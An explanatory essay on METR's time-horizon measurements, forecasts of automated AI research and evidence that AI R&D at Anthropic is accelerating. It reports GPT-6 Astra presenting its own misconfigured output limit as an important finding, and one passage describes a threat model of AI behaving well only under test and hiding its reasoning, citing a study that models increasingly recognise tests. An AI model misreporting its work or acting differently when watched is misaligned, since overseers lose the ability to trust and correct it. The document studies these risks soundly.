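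Evidence of acceleration also comes from outside the time-horizon data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes a METR assessment of Anthropic from November 5, 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. If growth in time horizons had sped up by the same amount, a four-month doubling time would have fallen to about two months, with a range of 1.3 to 3.1 months.

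That conversion is uncertain, because the index does not measure human hours and the estimate is for one company. One increase in speed also does not show that each doubling will be shorter than the last, since horizons could have moved to a faster exponential, as Rein thought they had in 2024. He recorded the interview just before the period when METR finds the acceleration, so his guess may have been right in September 2025 but too slow a year later.

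### What the trend depends on

Rein did not expect a trend over calendar time. He thought progress would depend on arbitrary decisions by AI companies, or on which of them Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, happened to favour in deals for computing power. He now thinks of the trend as closer to an economic model, in which firms with limited resources compete to train better systems. Filan compares it to a finding from the history of thermometers. When scientists tried to purify boiling water, its temperature became less predictable, while the steam stayed at a consistent temperature because of dust in the air. Many small, messy causes can produce a regular result, but this does not explain why the result should last.

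Rein points out that spending on AI training and the computing power it buys have probably grown exponentially too, which may explain the trend's regularity. If so, the trend could slow when the economy can no longer pay for ever larger data centres.

Suppose computing power grows fourfold a year and horizons double every four months, or grow eightfold a year. If computing power is the only cause, horizons grow as its 1.5th power. If growth in computing power then slowed to twofold a year, horizons would grow 2.8-fold a year, doubling every eight months. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours would take 27 months instead of 13 or 14.

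The slowdown would be smaller if better methods also contribute to the growth. If they account for half of it and keep improving at the same pace, the doubling time would be 5.3 months and the same increase would take 18 months. But researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which also need computing power, so methods might improve more slowly too.

New training methods could change the trend in either direction. Developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts, so part of the speed-up since 2024 may be temporary. A developer that raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its training computation increases it fiftyfold, on top of any growth in the total. After that, reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the total.

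Forecasters can also easily expect too much from a new method. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that more reinforcement learning would produce very fast progress in 2025, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached just over two hours. He concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps.

The research organization Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning is easier to use in these fields because programs can check the answers. Epoch AI did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark on which models work without external tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data. METR's suite consists mostly of the kind of task on which Epoch AI found acceleration, so its four-month trend may be faster than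 progress on other kinds of work.

Running costs could also limit the trend. Filan asks what would happen if an agent's cost rose with the length of its tasks, so that models could do a month of human work but hiring a human would be cheaper. Rein says METR had been limiting agents to about 8 million tokens per task, which Filan compares to six Bibles of text. On the longer tasks, an agent would take perhaps 10 to 50 actions, with a lot of reasoning before each, and some scaffolds had it propose several actions and choose the best. Rein thought this was still at least ten times cheaper than paying a qualified person.

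If an agent is ten times cheaper per attempt but succeeds only half the time, it needs two attempts on average, so it would still be five times cheaper as long as checking its work costs little. Whether the advantage lasts depends on how costs grow with task length. The agent stays ten times cheaper if its cost rises in proportion to length, but if its cost rises with the square of the length, a tenfold advantage at two hours disappears at 20 hours.

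Rein expects very long tasks to become expensive as models get better at using extra computation while they work, so he wants METR to measure the best success rate agents can achieve at each cost. A graph of horizons alone could keep rising after the longest tasks had become too expensive to be worth giving to an agent.

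## From long benchmark tasks to automated AI research

METR concentrates on software and research skills because it wants to know how close AI is to speeding up its own development. In the AXRP interview, Rein says AI progress comes from computing power, data, money and researchers' labour. Some economic models predict very rapid progress if AI systems could replace that labour. This process, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better AI systems, is called *recursive self-improvement*.

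Rein worries that one company could gain a great deal of power this way, which could harm political stability and democracy. The company's reasons for thinking its AI safe could also stop being true before anyone noticed. A system that understood how its developers test it might behave well only during tests, or write harmless-looking reasoning while hiding what it was doing. Models are already showing some of the ability this would take. A November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* describes a study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, which found that recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap.

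Replacing the researchers might not be enough, because research also needs computing power and data. Suppose progress is proportional to √(labour × computing power). A hundred times as much labour with the same computing power would give only ten times the progress. If every experiment needs a fixed amount of computing power and all the available computing power is already in use, more labour adds no progress. Rein says this kind of modelling is not METR's main strength and refers Filan to Epoch AI and the research group Forethought.

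### A threshold of one working week

Filan asks what time horizon would mean that AI is about to drive its own progress. Rein offers only a rule of thumb, which is that METR would be "a lot more concerned" at about 40 hours, because it would then be at least plausible that people could efficiently hand weeks of work to AI systems. On the four-month doubling trend, the horizon would reach 40 hours in December 2026.

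He has trusted this threshold less since METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI but believed it had sped them up. The trial made him less certain how people and AI systems work together. People might not be able to specify tasks clearly enough to delegate them, or automatic scoring might make agents look more capable than they are.

Rein gives no date for transformative AI. He says METR would love to make good forecasts, but he finds them really hard. Much of METR's work is instead "nowcasting", or finding out how good AI systems are today, and even its staff disagree about that. He also doubts that capability measurements will stay useful for judging risk once AI can do AI research well. The risk would then depend more on how well people can monitor and control the systems, which METR had begun working on ways to measure.

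### Messy tasks and other fields

Benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Kwa and colleagues gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task a *messiness* score, with one point for each of 16 features it had, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or the need to coordinate in real time. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

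Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length predicted, by about 8 percentage points for each extra point of messiness. If the relation stayed linear, going from 3 points to 9 would lower the success rate by about 48 percentage points, though METR had no tasks that messy to check this on. Success rates rose at similar speeds on messier and cleaner tasks, which suggests that messiness delays progress rather than stopping it, at least up to 8 points.

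Rein's main worry about these ratings is that they are subjective. One colleague would not call any of METR's tasks messy, because a program scores them and the instructions tell the agent what to do. In real work, much of the difficulty is figuring out what to do.

Kwa also led a study of time horizons in other fields, using rougher estimates of how long the tasks take people. On question-answering benchmarks such as GPQA, the horizons and doubling times were fairly similar to METR's. On OSWorld, where an agent has to use ordinary software by clicking, the doubling time was similar but the horizon was only a couple of minutes. Models were weaker at tasks involving images, and METR's tasks are almost entirely text, but Rein says the size of the gap between the horizons still confuses him. The horizon for self-driving grew more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months.

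If AI's time horizon is much shorter in one domain than in another but doubles at a similar rate, the first domain lags behind. For example, if computer use starts at two minutes and software at two hours, computer use is about six doublings behind, or two years at four months per doubling. This delay matters for automating research only if the research requires the weaker skill.

### Passing tests and saving time

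In the weeks before the interview, Rein labelled many dozens of attempts at SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real repairs to open-source software. He was looking for correct repairs that failed because the tests fit only the original programmer's version, and for repairs that passed but broke other code or were too poor to use. Rein generally prefers realistic benchmarks like this one to simple tests of isolated skills. He thinks models are so inconsistent that narrow tests may never add up to a precise understanding of them.

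In March 2026 METR reported that maintainers of these projects would reject roughly half of the AI repairs that pass the tests. The agents could not revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor normally can, so better prompting or a round of comments might make some of the rejected repairs acceptable. The effect on a time horizon could still be large. If maintainers rejected half of the passing work at every task length, an agent would have no 50% horizon for acceptable work, since even a perfect test score would mean only 50% of its work was acceptable.

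METR's developer trial measured how AI affects the time people take to complete tasks. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they had contributed to for about five years on average, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%.

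Rein thinks this result conflicts less with the time horizons than it seems to. The developers knew their projects thoroughly, while METR's task lengths are based on how long newcomers take. The result is also old, since METR collected the data between February and June 2025, before GPT-5.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, but neither result was clearly different from zero. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR did not trust these numbers. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If they were the people AI helps most, the trial missed the largest time savings. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which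 changed who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

These problems make the second trial poor evidence that the effect is small. METR has since looked for alternatives to such trials, including an analysis of 5,305 transcripts of its staff using Claude Code.

### Four skills out of five

Filan's main objection is about bottlenecks. If recursive self-improvement requires five skills, he says, there is a huge difference between AI that has four of them and AI that has all five. A benchmark that covers only some of the skills could therefore be a poor guide to when self-improvement will begin.

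Suppose each of five skills takes up a fifth of the time in a research project, and AI makes four of them ten times faster. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did those four parts instantly, the project could go only five times faster, a limit that disappears once AI has the fifth skill too.

Rein calls the concern "pretty legit", but replies that METR's tasks are varied, so results on them should correlate with the skills METR doesn't measure. Filan suggests setting aside a fifth of the tasks and checking whether results on the rest predict results on that fifth. Rein points out that a random fifth would be too similar to the rest, and that the reserved tasks should differ in some systematic way. METR had not done this, though he thinks the messiness analysis partly does.

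Correlation between skills doesn't fully answer Filan's objection, which is about the absolute level of a model's weakest skill. A model that is better at programming may also be better at choosing research questions, yet still be far too bad at choosing them to replace a person.

### Judgment and research work in late 2026

METR's November 2026 tests included some of the skills that Filan worried about. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks require judgments that no program can check. The same models were still improving exponentially on some verifiable tasks, so they could do well on those without having human-level judgment.

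Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found a similar pattern at Epoch AI. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, they gave models five kinds of regular staff work and graded the results by Epoch's standards for employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if a person had submitted it.

Some of the failures were mistakes of judgment. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented this as an important finding about the models it was testing. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. Epoch had to drop one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are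 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these newer models also fell short of the employee standard.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on November 18, 2026, OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed actual AI research tasks without help. In October they completed 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 25% for writing the code that serves models to users to 79% for monitoring training runs.

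A 46% success rate implies a 50% horizon of roughly three hours or a little less, whereas in May METR had used its old suite to estimate the best model's horizon at more than 16 hours. Rein and Barnes had warned about this kind of gap between benchmark tasks and people's own jobs that month, while discussing common misreadings of METR's chart.

OpenAI's figures also show how fast the gap might close. If success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5 on METR's suite, raising the success rate from 23% to 46% takes 1.8 doublings of the horizon. Since the rise took seven months, the horizon would have doubled about every four months, which matches Rein's guess. This is a rough calculation, because researchers probably give agents different tasks as the agents improve. But it suggests that horizons on real research tasks may follow METR's trend from a much lower starting point.

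### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Agents can speed up research without completing whole tasks alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

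This design avoids the main problem of the second developer trial because nobody has to work without AI. For the same reason, it compares two models but doesn't measure how much AI helps in total. The task also suits agents because anyone can measure the result with a clock.

Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the total from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He argues that standard economic models then imply that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output. In one common model, output is proportional to the amount of coding raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If that share is a third, eight times as much code doubles output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. The argument holds only if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's METR colleagues disagree with his conclusion.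 If computing power is scarce, AI progress also may not speed up as much as output per researcher does.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which concluded that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR's staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, examined internal data and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate depends considerably on the comparison:

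| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

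METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

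Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. It also said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

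### Short timelines and the case against them

For people who expect automated research soon, the Anthropic assessment matters more than any single time horizon. If AI has already nearly doubled the pace of progress, better models should arrive sooner and speed up the work again. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz concludes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. He also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would be leading research there by mid-2027, and that the research would plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

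This argument can hold for some time despite the poor results on judgment tasks. Much AI research is work that a program can check, such as making code run faster or a model predict text better. People could choose the questions while agents do the rest, which in the five-skill example could still make research several times faster. Forecasters have also tended to underestimate progress. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

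Dates from time horizons and simple models vary more. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*, written after the TH1.1 update, takes growth of about tenfold a year as a sign that artificial general intelligence is about three years away, though its author expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. In February 2026, Kwa published an eight-parameter model that predicts AI research will be 99% automated around 2032.

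Sceptics doubt that success on checkable tasks carries over to the rest of research. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised by the models' failures on METR's open-ended tasks. He welcomed the tasks but said that much more work is needed for a fuller understanding. He and Arvind Narayanan had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less likely it is to resemble complex professional work. If so, METR's graph could keep rising while people still did the hardest parts of research, and those parts would limit how fast research advances.

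Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, criticized the graph itself in 2025. They argued that the time a task takes people is a poor guide to whether AI can do it, so the results depend on which tasks the researchers choose. Time horizons differ greatly between software and computer use, which supports their argument. It is less convincing as a reason to dismiss the trend in software, where the best models have since matched or exceeded Rein's projection.

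The two sides disagree most about whether judgment will improve along with checkable skills. In 2025, Rein listed among METR's open questions how far training on verifiable tasks carries over to messier ones, and how much human data developers would need if it doesn't. Epoch's chart-making task shows that AI can take over a piece of office work once models are good enough. Progress in designing useful evaluations is harder to forecast, because no model in METR's test has managed it yet, so there are no successes from which to calculate a doubling time.
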